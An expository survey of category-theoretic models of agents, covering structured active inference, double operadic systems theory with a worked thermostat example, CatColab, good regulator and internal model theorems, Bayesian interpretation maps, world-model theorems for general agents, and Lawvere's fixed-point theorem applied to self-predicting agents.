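Active inference usually separates an agent from its environment with a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the two must pass. In most models, the blanket consists of fixed sets of observations and actions. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) points out that this gives no standard way to model someone getting on a bicycle or starting to drive a car.

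Smithe instead gives each agent's model an explicit interface, in which the possible inputs can depend on what the agent is doing. A person with open eyes can receive any image from a large set I, but a person with closed eyes receives only darkness. Smithe writes this interface as the polynomial yᴵ + y. Each term is a configuration of the agent, and its exponent is the set of inputs the agent can receive in that configuration. The same notation describes software. A calculator accepts two numbers for addition but only one for a change of sign, so an agent that uses it needs an interface that distinguishes the two operations.

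An agent then consists of a generative model and a controller with the complementary interface. The controller takes the current belief and an observation and returns a new belief and an action. When connected, the model and controller need no outside input, so the agent can run them forward to predict what its actions would lead to. The definition specifies the types of inputs and outputs but not how good the results are, so a controller that ignored every observation would also satisfy it.

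Interfaces can be nested. A manager agent can receive observations from two lower-level agents and send each of them actions, while the three together present a single interface to everything else. Smithe says that the composition rules determine all the connections, so software could in principle generate them. In *As One and Many* (2024), by contrast, a collective needs no manager to count as a larger agent with its own generative model, provided it maintains a Markov blanket as a group.

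Smithe also expects two safety benefits. First, a plan becomes a sequence of actions, and a program could check before the agent acts that each action is available in the state the previous ones lead to. This modest check would reject a plan to pedal before getting on the bicycle, but not a plan to ride it into a crowd. Second, goals could be formal statements that the agent must satisfy, and a designer could withhold a goal until someone had certified that pursuing it was safe. That certification depends on a logic for these systems that the paper only sketches.

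The paper is an extended abstract on work in progress, with a fuller account promised. Similar interfaces have since appeared in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which uses polynomials to describe software agents and networks of genes, so that a capability is defined by its interface and not by a neural network's weights. It states that the shared description does not make the two kinds of system the same.

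### Objections to the free-energy principle

The free-energy principle is the broader claim that any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment must minimise free energy. Critics have called it unfalsifiable, and Smithe's thesis acknowledges that its proponents have stated it quite informally. The results about Bayesian lenses are theorems about probability, so they do not depend on the principle or on whether brains minimise free energy.

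The thesis relies on a narrower claim, that predictive coding describes circuits in the brain. Researchers had been deriving the equations for each hierarchical circuit from scratch, and Smithe constructs functors that produce a circuit's equations from those of its parts. The construction explains why such circuits would need connections in both directions, as anatomists observe in the cortex. It assumes that all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and that the resulting beliefs have small variance. These assumptions are specific enough to be false for a particular circuit, which makes them easier to test than a principle that seems to fit everything.

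Another difficulty is that active inference uses the prior to represent both what the agent expects and what it wants. An observer who sees only the prior can't tell a system that is confident of being warm from one that is trying to get warm. Structured active inference could resolve this by specifying goals separately from the prior, although Smithe has not yet worked out the details.

Smithe replies to the charge of unfalsifiability that category theory can at least make the question precise. The question becomes whether every dynamical system of a suitable type can be described as playing a statistical game. The thesis leaves this open, along with a general formulation of active inference. If the answer is yes, the free-energy principle would be as universal as its supporters claim, but the objection would also be stronger, because playing a statistical game would not distinguish a brain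 from any other system of that type. Distinguishing them would require a stricter test of when a system's physical states count as beliefs, which interpretation maps are meant to provide.

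## Categorical systems theory

Learners, players and Bayesian reasoners each use a different kind of lens, and each kind comes with a fixed idea of what a component is. The double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS, leaves that idea open. Libkind and Myers, who developed it with ARIA funding, observe that people who model epidemics, circuits and software mean different things by "system" and have no need to agree. They define a systems theory as one particular way of answering six questions:

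1. What is a system? It might be a set of states with a rule for change, or a diagram of how some parts fit together.
2. What is the interface of a system?
3. Which patterns can connect interfaces?
4. What system results when a pattern connects several systems?
5. What is a map from one system to another, and what does it do to their interfaces?
6. When do maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes?

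### Wiring systems and mapping systems

One of Libkind and Myers's examples uses Petri nets whose tokens stand for people. The first net describes infection, which turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. The second describes recovery, which turns an infected person into a recovered one. Each net exposes its two populations as its interface. A wiring pattern that identifies the two infected populations with each other produces the standard epidemic model, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered.

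A map compares two whole systems instead of joining them. The epidemic model has a coarse-graining map to a simpler model without immunity, which merges the recovered people with the susceptible ones. It also has an inclusion map into a larger model in which infected people either recover or die. Other maps show that one system simulates another.

A double category has two kinds of arrow, so it can represent both relations. In DOTS, the objects are interfaces, the arrows in one direction are wiring patterns, and the arrows in the other are maps between interfaces. A square with two arrows of each kind as its sides means that the maps respect the wiring. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, describes the first direction as being for composition and the second for behaviour.

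Earlier approaches handled only part of this. Some used operads, which are collections of nestable operations that combine several things into one. An operad lists the wiring patterns explicitly, but it has no maps between systems. Baez and others added maps in 2017, though only between systems with identical interfaces. Others used symmetric monoidal categories, in which a system is itself an arrow from an input interface to an output interface. This requires everything in an interface to be either an input or an output, but the infected population in the epidemic model is neither. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis added maps between systems with different interfaces but kept the division into inputs and outputs. Systems in this tradition also connect end to end, which leads modellers to design each interface for one particular connection.

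DOTS combines the explicit wiring patterns of the operads with maps like Courser's. The 2025 paper uses a symmetric monoidal double category of interfaces that acts on systems, rather than using double operads directly as its name suggests. The two structures are closely related, and the paper states their exact relation as a conjecture.

### Moore machines and a thermostat

A Moore machine has a set of states S, a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O, and two functions:

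r : S → O  and  u : S × I → S

The readout r gives the output in each state, and the update u takes the current state and an input from outside and returns the next state. Together they form a lens, with r as the forward map and u as the backward map.

A room with a heater is a simple example. Its state is the temperature T in whole degrees, which is also its output. Its input is the heater setting, and

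u(T, on) = T + 1  and  u(T, off) = T − 1

The controller is a second Moore machine. Its state m is the last temperature reading, its output is "on" if m is below 20 and "off" otherwise, and its update replaces m with the new reading.

The wiring diagram that connects them is also a lens. Its forward map takes the outputs of the two machines, a temperature t and a heater setting h, and shows only t to the outside. Its backward map sends h to the room and t to the controller:

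w(t, h) = t  and  w*((t, h), tick) = (h, t)

The combined system's only external input is the "tick". Composing the lenses by the usual rule gives a single Moore machine with states (T, m). At each tick, T rises by 1 if m is below 20 and falls by 1 otherwise, and m becomes the old value of T. If both start at 18, the first six steps are as follows.

| Step | Temperature | Stored reading | Heater |
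|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | On |
| 1 | 19 | 18 | On |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | On |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | Off |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | Off |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | Off |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | On |

The seventh step returns the system to its state at step 1, so the temperature cycles between 18 and 21 every six steps. The swing is this wide because the controller acts on a reading that is one step old. Neither machine cycles on its own, because the room steadily warms or cools while its input stays the same, and the controller only copies its input.

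This wiring only copies, drops and redirects signals. Libkind and Myers show that such diagrams are exactly the lenses that can be built from those operations alone. A general lens can also compute. For example, a modeller could discard the controller and use a lens whose backward map compares the room's temperature with 20 and sends back "on" or "off". The room would then swing between 19 and 20, with no delay, and the thermostat would consist of one machine and some wiring. DOTS allows both models, and a modeller who wants the computation to stay inside the components can use Libkind and Myers's method for restricting interactions to plain wiring.

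### Maps between machines

A map from one Moore machine to another consists of a function s on states, a translation a of outputs and a translation b of inputs, where b may also depend on the current output. They must satisfy

r₂(s(x)) = a(r₁(x))  and  u₂(s(x), b(r₁(x), i)) = s(u₁(x, i))

for every state x and input i. The second condition means that updating the first machine and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then updating the second machine.

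Suppose an engineer has a more detailed model of the room that also counts how many steps the heater has run. Forgetting the count is a map from the detailed room to the simple one, since the count never affects the temperature. By the answer to the sixth question, this map and the identity map on the controller together give a map from the detailed thermostat to the simple one. The engineer can therefore conclude, without running the detailed model, that it has the same temperature swing between 18 and 21.

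The conditions also exclude some natural simplifications. For example, we could describe the room only as "cold" below 20 and "warm" otherwise, keeping the heater setting as the input. With the heater off, a room at 21 stays warm but a room at 20 becomes cold. A warm room with the heater off therefore has no single next state, so no Moore machine with those two states and the same inputs can be the target of such a map.

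### Changing the tangency

A Moore machine's update function returns the next state. A tangency replaces the next state with some other notion of change. For each state space S, it supplies a space TS of possible changes, and the update becomes a function from states and inputs to TS. Everything else, including the use of lenses for wiring, stays the same.

| What the update returns | Kind of system | The room with its heater on |
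|---|---|---|
| The next state | Moore machine | T + 1 |
| A set of possible next states | Nondeterministic Moore machine | T + 1 or T − 1 |
| A probability distribution over next states | Partially observable Markov decision process | T + 1 with probability 0.9, T − 1 with probability 0.1 |
| A rate of change | Differential equation | dT/dt equals the heating power |

In a Markov decision process, the inputs are actions and the outputs are what an agent can observe. The update can also return a reward. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) gives an example with differential equations for rabbits and foxes. The rabbit equation has a death rate as an input, and the fox equation has a birth rate as an input. A lens that makes the rabbits' death rate proportional to the number of foxes, and the foxes' birth rate proportional to the number of rabbits,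 produces the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic predator-prey model.

Maps between tangencies convert one kind of system into another. Libkind and Myers give the example of Euler's method, which turns a differential equation into a machine that runs in steps, each adding the rate of change times a fixed step length to the current state. Converting the parts and then wiring them together gives the same machine as wiring them together and then converting the whole.

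The converted machine may still behave differently from the original equation. Take a smooth thermostat whose heating power is 20 − m, so that it cools the room when m is above 20, and whose stored reading gradually follows the temperature:

dT/dt = 20 − m  and  dm/dt = T − m

If both values start at 18, the temperature approaches 20 in smaller and smaller swings. Euler's method with a step length of 1 instead gives the temperatures 18, 20, 22, 22, 20 and 18, and then repeats them forever. Shorter steps remove this problem, but it can't be detected from the structure that DOTS preserves.

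### Behaviours as maps out of a clock

A clock is a Moore machine whose states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and whose single input moves it from n to n + 1. A map from the clock to the thermostat assigns a state (T, m) to each tick. The conditions above require the state at tick n + 1 to be the update of the state at tick n, so the map is a trajectory. The table of six steps is the start of one such trajectory. If the target machine is open, the map also specifies the input at every tick.

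Other behaviours are maps from other source machines. A steady state is a map from a machine that has one state and never changes. The thermostat's repeating pattern is a map from a machine that cycles through six states. This pattern is an attractor because the thermostat ends up in it from any starting state.

Myers proved a general theorem that behaviours of this form, including trajectories, steady states and periodic orbits, compose by matrix arithmetic, as in Spivak's account of steady states. In the thermostat, the room has a trajectory for every starting temperature and sequence of heater settings, and the controller has one for every starting value of m and sequence of readings. Composing them means keeping only the pairs that agree on both wires at every tick, which leaves exactly one trajectory for each starting state of the whole system.

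The ordinary clock doesn't work for machines that involve chance. A map from it must send each tick to a definite state, which is possible only if the machine's next state is certain. Until 2026 researchers did not know whether stochastic machines had suitable clocks. Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, constructed one by putting the randomness into the clock. In the simplest version, the clock's state is a list of random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each tick adds another. A map to the room with the unreliable heater could make the heater fail whenever the latest number is below 0.1.

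Their main theorem uses a slightly more abstract clock, which records the information available at each time. It shows that maps out of this clock correspond one to one with the behaviours probability theorists already use. These are random sequences of states, inputs and outputs in which the chance of each next state, given all the information so far, is the one the machine specifies. An input can't depend on future chance events. The theorem requires the wiring and the maps between interfaces to be deterministic, so a modeller has to represent a noisy wire as a component.

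Lynch and colleagues prove no corresponding theorem for nondeterministic machines, because they know of no established definition of behaviour for it to match. They define behaviours as maps out of a clock that adds an arbitrary choice at each tick, and leave readers to judge whether the definition is useful. Unusually, a behaviour under this definition is a branching tree of runs rather than a single run. If the heater may either work or fail, for example, a behaviour must include both possibilities at every step. They also propose clocks for branching time, based on paths through a graph. Clocks for continuous-time stochastic systems and for imprecise probability, which mixes chance with nondeterminism, remain conjectural.

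### Incomplete behaviours and missing goals

When chance is involved, matching up valid trajectories of two systems does not always give a valid behaviour of the combined system. Suppose two rooms have heaters that each fail 10% of the time. If a single random number decided both failures, each room considered alone would still behave correctly, but the heaters would fail together 10% of the time. When DOTS places two stochastic machines side by side, their updates are independent, so both heaters should fail together only 1% of the time.

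Libkind and Myers accept that the behaviours of the parts don't always determine those of the whole. Often a modeller can derive only some of the composite's behaviours from its components' behaviours, and then has to study the rest. Corfield uses the laxness of a functor to learn how far a property such as reachability fails to compose. In the thermostat, a suitable sequence of heater settings could take the room to any temperature, and a suitable sequence of readings could make the controller produce any later sequence of settings. These facts don't imply that the temperature will stay between 18 and 21 if the system starts at 18. Deriving such a bound from the parts requires a stronger kind of statement about each one, such as the certificates that researchers have begun to attach to machines.

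The definitions also don't distinguish agents from other systems. The room and the controller are both Moore machines, and the wiring treats them alike. If a technician reverses the controller's comparison, so that it switches the heater on at 20 degrees and above, the result is still a Moore machine with the same interface and wiring, but a room that starts at 18 degrees now gets colder forever. Most people would say that the first controller has a goal and the second is faulty, but DOTS has no term for this difference. Adding rewards doesn't provide one, since a reward is just another value the update returns, and nothing requires any component to maximise it. This generality is a strength in a theory meant to cover circuits and epidemics, but a theory of agents needs a further condition on which systems count as agents.

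### CatColab

The Topos Institute's web application CatColab lets people build formal models together. In CatColab, a double category describes a modelling language, such as Petri nets, and each diagram a user draws is a model in that language. DOTS instead uses double categories to organise systems and their interfaces, but the two projects share people and methods. *ACT for modeling* reports that developers are implementing ideas from DOTS in CatColab.

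CatColab gained composition only recently. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) still described building models out of smaller ones as a plan. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced a first version in January, along with a check of whether a Petri net can reach a given state and the software's first simulations involving chance. By June, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users could compose models in every language the software offered by identifying variables that the models share. The infection and recovery nets fit together this way. The thermostat needs the other kind of composition, which feeds outputs into inputs.

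The software's developers also acknowledge limits in its mathematics. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) says that general differential equations do not fit usefully into the original design, and proposes a small change to the definitions that would accommodate them. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, July 2026) presents a way to connect the software to Decapodes, a separate program for specifying equations from physics.

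### Classifying AI agents by architecture

Some researchers have begun to use similar mathematics to compare designs for AI agents. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) defines a category whose objects are architectures and whose arrows are translations between them. An architecture specifies which modules exist and how they connect, what forms the agent's knowledge can take, and which constraints a valid implementation must satisfy. A concrete agent is a functor that assigns an actual process to each module. The paper compares this to a car assembly line, where the order of the steps stays the same whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts. The case studies include reinforcement learning, a version of it with causal models, and AIXI.

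So far this is mainly a vocabulary. It can be used to state precisely that two designs share a workflow but organise knowledge differently. The properties that matter most, such as whether an agent learns reliably, usually depend on the implementation. Changing a learner's learning rate or reversing the thermostat's comparison leaves the modules and connections unchanged. The constraints could exclude the bad versions, but someone would then have to prove that each implementation satisfies them. De los Riscos and colleagues describe their work as a first step and leave assessing agents in actual environments for later.

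*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) applies the framework to existing software. A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Banu treats a harness as an architecture, but here the third component assigns a model to each stage instead of listing constraints. The accompanying programs translate a harness into five agent frameworks. All five translations preserved three types of certificate, even though two of the translations rearranged the connections between stages.

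A certificate survives translation if the translated harness still carries its statement, parameters and evidence, and a program can repeat the original check on them. One certificate, for example, states that critical operations continue under any load. An engineer who moves an agent to a new framework can use these checks to detect a lost safeguard, but Banu is explicit that they do not cover the correctness of the output or the behaviour of the model. The only experiment with real language models tested, with two models on one task, whether the harness would pass work to a stronger model when the quality was too low.

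## When a system can be said to model its environment

A decision theory applies only to something that has beliefs, so agent foundations also needs an account of which physical systems have them. Categorical systems theory does not supply one. The thermostat's controller stores a number, but its definition as a Moore machine does not determine whether that number is a belief about the room. Attempts to answer such questions with category theory build on two older results, both of which infer from a system's success at control that it contains a model.

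### Good regulators and internal models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in the title of a paper that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but they proved something weaker. Their regulator observes the system's state and chooses a response, and it is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Some good regulators choose at random between responses that work equally well. The simplest ones always respond to a given state in the same way, so their behaviour is a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the function could be constant, so a regulator with the same response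 to every state would count as a model.

The internal model principle is a related idea from control theory. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that fully cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses maps between systems to restate Hepburn and Wonham's version. An environment, which nothing else affects, produces the disturbances. A plant responds to the environment and a controller, and the controller observes the plant. A target set contains the combinations of environment and plant states that count as success.

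Baltieri and colleagues define a model of a system X as a map from X to a simpler system M. Like the maps between Moore machines, it must respect the updates. It must also be surjective, meaning that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. For systems with inputs, the map on inputs must be surjective too. M is then a coarse-grained version of X. The model is trivial if X splits into M and a remainder, and neither affects the other, because M then carries no information about the rest of X.

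### A disturbance of period three

The following example is not from the paper but satisfies its assumptions. A machine hums at levels 0, 1 and 3 in turn, then starts again. Each time the hum restarts, a lamp on the machine changes colour, from red to green to blue and back to red. The environment therefore has nine states, which run R0, R1, R2, G0, G1, G2, B0, B1, B2 and then return to R0. The plant is the sound p at a listener's ear. The controller is a pair of headphones with a state c, which is 0, 1 or 2. If e is the phase of the hum and n(0) = 0, n(1) = 1 and n(2) = 3, the next sound is

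p′ = n(e) − n(c)

The target is silence, p = 0. When the ear is silent, the controller moves on to the next phase. Otherwise it uses the sound to correct itself. No two pairs of different levels have the same difference, so a nonzero sound reveals which phase the machine was in one step earlier, and the controller jumps to the phase two steps after that one.

The internal model principle needs four assumptions. The first is just the arrangement of environment, plant and controller. The second is that from every starting state the whole system eventually enters a set of target states that it never leaves. In the example, from any of the 189 possible starting states, within four steps the ear is silent and c matches the phase of the hum, and both remain true from then on. Nine states meet both conditions, one for each state of the machine. Silence alone would not define such a set, because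 the sound can be zero for one step while the controller is in the wrong phase. Baltieri and colleagues call the set of target states the attracting full system, and the controller restricted to it the attracting controller.

The third assumption is that the attracting controller runs without using its input. The headphones satisfy it, because the ear is always silent by then and c cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Baltieri and colleagues derive from these three assumptions that the controller models the attracting full system, which includes the controller itself. In the example, the map sends each of the nine states to its value of c.

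The fourth assumption is that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the full system. The controller then models the environment alone, through the map

ν(colour, phase) = phase

For instance, when R2 changes to G0, the controller moves from 2 to 0. The model omits the lamp's colour, but it is not trivial. The colour changes exactly when the phase returns to 0, so the controller's state carries information about when that will happen.

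The last two assumptions are demanding. A controller that has to keep correcting for noise violates the third, because it never runs without its input. The thermostat violates it too, because its stored reading keeps following the temperature. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to motivate. If the headphones had a switch that did nothing, each state of the machine would occur with two states of the full system. This would violate the assumption, although the headphones would cancel the hum as well as before.

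### From a model to a belief

Baltieri and colleagues obtain beliefs by taking preimages under the model map, so each controller state stands for the set of environment states that the map sends to it.

| Controller state | Level subtracted | Environment states it stands for | Next controller state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | R0, G0, B0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | R1, G1, B1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | R2, G2, B2 | 0 |

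An observer can treat the first row as the belief that the machine is in R0, G0 or B0. This belief is possibilistic because it is a set of possible states without probabilities. The paper's main theorem is that, for systems without inputs, every model in the control theorist's sense yields a consistent interpretation as possibilistic Bayesian filtering. Bayesian filtering means tracking a changing hidden state by updating a belief after each observation.

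The filtering obtained this way makes no real use of observations. The interpretation replaces the machine's true dynamics with a coarser version, in which R0 may lead to R1, G1 or B1, because the controller does not distinguish those three states. Even observing that the machine was in R0 would therefore leave all three possible as the next state. Beliefs attached to different controller states also never overlap. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that filtering interpretations are the more general notion of a model, and that the internal model principle yields only a special kind.

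### Interpretation maps and Markov categories

The general notion comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which defines when an observer can consistently treat the states of a machine with inputs as beliefs. An interpretation consists of a model and a map. The model gives the probabilities of a hidden variable's next value and of the machine's next input. The interpretation map ψ assigns each machine state a probability distribution over the hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from y to y′, ψ(y′) is the Bayesian posterior of ψ(y) given that input.

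One of their examples is a counter that stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two biases a coin has. If the coin lands heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, the map gives the first possibility a probability of 3^d / (3^d + 1). At d = 2 this is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, another head should triple the odds to 27 to 1, which is what the map gives at d = 3.

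Virgo, Biehl and McGregor state the consistency condition as an equation between string diagrams in a Markov category. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category whose diagrams can also copy or delete the information on any wire. Copying the result of one die roll is different from rolling two dice, and this difference defines which processes are deterministic. The arrows can be probabilistic processes or relations that only list possible outcomes. The equation makes sense in both cases, which is how Baltieri and colleagues could apply it to controllers. Interpretation maps lack the two-way structure of lenses, but Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conjecture that the maps would need it for Bayesian smoothing, which also revises beliefs about the past.

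*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions influence a hidden state and earn rewards, but the decision-maker receives only partial information about that state. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and it always outputs the best action given its current belief. In the paper's example, adapted from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs one action when this number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise, which is the optimal policy for Sondik's problem.

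The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Its actions must be optimal under the attributed model but may be poor in the actual environment. Biehl and Virgo aim for precision rather than realism. They define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation, and they assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and that belief updating is exact.

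### Too many interpretations, or only trivial ones

The counter's dynamics alone do not determine what its state represents. If the two possible biases are 2/3 and 1/3, the map 2^d / (2^d + 1) is equally consistent, and the same counter at d = 2 represents a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The inputs also need not come from a coin, since consistency depends only on the machine and the model attributed to it.

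Other machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state represents the same belief. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove this for discrete machines in which any state can follow any other on any input. Each state would then have to represent the correct posterior after every possible history. The result holds however small the transition probabilities are, so even a tiny chance of jumping to an arbitrary value would leave the counter with only trivial interpretations. They expect similar consistency conditions to exist for approximate inference, which might be less fragile.

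Virgo and colleagues' 2025 theorem applies to every good regulator, including those that cannot fully observe their environment, but it explicitly depends on an observer's choices. The observer selects a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the joint system never leaves. The belief attributed to the agent in a given state is the set of environment states that occur with that state in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently and imply that the goal is met. A consistent update may discard information, but it may not rule out any environment state that the model and the observations allow.

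The thermostat is a good regulator if the good set consists of temperatures from 18 to 21. Its repeating six-step cycle is one regulating set, but there are larger ones.

| Stored reading | Heater | Room temperature, using the cycle | Room temperature, using the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | On | 19 | 18, 19 or 20 |
| 19 | On | 18 or 20 | 18, 19 or 20 |
| 20 | Off | 19 or 21 | 19, 20 or 21 |
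| 21 | Off | 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |

With the cycle, the observations matter. A stored reading of 19 leaves 18 and 20 as possible temperatures. If the next reading is 18, the room must now be at 19, which is what a stored 18 represents. If the next reading is 20, the room must be at 21, but a stored 20 represents "19 or 21", so the controller has lost some information. With the largest regulating set, the same controller in the same state often has a vaguer belief.

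The theorem also covers a doorstop, which holds a door open but has only one state. The belief attributed to it never changes, so its model is trivial. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose state changes with each clue and witness. They leave a precise account of the difference to later work.

An observer must decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. The designer's intentions or an organism's evolutionary history could narrow these choices. Virgo and colleagues also suggest studying every possible boundary and goal at once, scoring interpretations numerically, or giving priority to the goal of continuing to exist. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets a system's outward behaviour without reference to its internal state.

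### Theorems about capable agents

Another group of theorems assumes an agent that succeeds at many goals. Zhihui Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still loosely defined. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. They prove that anyone can recover such an estimate from the choices of a sufficiently general agent.

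Suppose that turning on a heater warms the room with probability 0.9. The agent must turn it on 100 times, but its first action commits it to one of two goals, that the heater works at most k times or that it works more than k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 on, so the point where it switches reveals a probability near 0.9. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

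√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The heater goals have 201 sub-goals, so with δ = 0.1 the error is at most about 0.03. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

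The theorem assumes that the agent observes the environment fully. It shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no such model. An earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt in 2024, shows that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Pursuing new goals in a fixed environment requires less causal knowledge, because an agent can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other.

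*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and do not see the full state. The extension holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals still refer to the true states, so after choosing the likelier goal, the agent can move at random and succeed without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying dynamics.

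The theorems of Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the model they recover must be approximately correct, whereas an interpretation map can assign beliefs that are consistent but false. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can fit beliefs and preferences even to a purely random policy, which would not show that the agent had learned anything. Testing an agent on many goals excludes many interpretations that a single goal would allow, although someone still has to specify the states, actions and goals.

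Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of tasks. Nayebi proves that, under partial observability, an agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions in those tasks. The tasks do not force it to make any other distinctions. For example, the headphones can cancel the hum perfectly without representing the colour of the lamp.

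## Agents inside their environment and agents that model themselves

Every construction so far assumes that a modeller has already drawn a boundary between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent is made of the same material as the rest of the world, and that nothing in that material marks where the agent's inputs and outputs are.

The objection raises two difficulties. A world that contains an agent can also contain predictions about that agent, which the agent may read before it acts. There may also be several reasonable places to draw the boundary between agent and world, or the boundary may move while the agent is running. Category theory has a theorem that bears on self-prediction and several ways to describe a boundary that isn't fixed.

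### Lawvere's theorem and the contrarian

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem comes from his 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, which proposed a common source for arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski. The theorem concerns a table whose rows and columns are both labelled by the elements of a set A, and whose entries come from a set B. If every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, a value b with g(b) = b.

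For the proof, go down the diagonal of the table and apply g to each entry. This gives a function h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By assumption h is one of the rows, say row a, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Setting x = a gives

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a))

so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Suppose each agent in some class reads a description of an agent and then goes left or right. Let E(a, x) be what agent a does after reading the description of agent x. With three agents, the table of E might look like this.

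| | Reads agent 1 | Reads agent 2 | Reads agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Left | Right | Right |
| Agent 2 | Left | Left | Right |
| Agent 3 | Right | Left | Right |

A contrarian reads an agent's description, predicts what that agent would do on reading its own description, and does the opposite. The diagonal entries are left, left and right, so the contrarian's row is right, right, left. It differs from agent 1 in the first column, from agent 2 in the second and from agent 3 in the third. Adding the contrarian as a fourth row also adds a fourth column, and the new diagonal entry would have to be the opposite of itself. Swapping left and right has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem a larger table cannot include its own contrarian either. A class of agents with two definite actions therefore cannot contain perfect predictors of all its members and also leave agents free to act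 on those predictions.

*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) presents the standard proof that some program outputs its own index in the list of all programs. An agent can therefore hold a complete description of itself. This alone does not produce the contradiction, which also requires a prediction that always arrives and is always correct.

Higuchi shows that for ordinary sets, the theorem's assumption can hold only if there is exactly one possible output, so the theorem is useful there only for proving things impossible. But *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) points out that the proof works in any category with finite products, which are a way of pairing things up and copying them. Only the arrows of that category have to appear as rows, and there may be far fewer arrows than functions. A modeller who wants agents that predict themselves can therefore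 look for a category in which "do the opposite" has a fixed point, or change the equation.

### Undefined outputs

Domain theory, which computer scientists use to give meaning to programs that may run forever, adds a value ⊥ ("bottom") for "no output". Functions must be monotone, meaning that more information in the input can add to the output but never retract any of it. The opposite of ⊥ is then ⊥, so ⊥ is the missing fixed point. The contrarian waits for a prediction of its own action while the predictor waits for that action, so the contrarian never acts.

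In this setting the theorem's assumption can hold in a world with many different objects. In Higuchi's example, the objects are sets of natural numbers. Each set also describes a behaviour by encoding a list of instructions, such as "always output 4" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Every permitted function has such a list, so the sets describe every permitted behaviour.

*The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) uses domains to define "computable open games". In an ordinary open game, the context fixes the player's observation before the player moves. In a computable open game, the observation may depend on the move. If h maps moves to observations and σ is the player's strategy, the player's move is the least solution of y = σ(h(y)), found by starting from ⊥ and repeatedly applying h and then σ.

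Hedges's example is a version of matching pennies in which each player can respond to the other's move. The first player gets 1 if the pennies match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If the first player copies the second and the second always plays heads, both play heads. This is an equilibrium because the second player would also lose with tails. If the first player copies and the second does the opposite, the two together form a contrarian, and play deadlocks at ⊥, with each waiting for the other. Hedges rules this out as an equilibrium by assuming that players prefer any payoff, even 0, to none.

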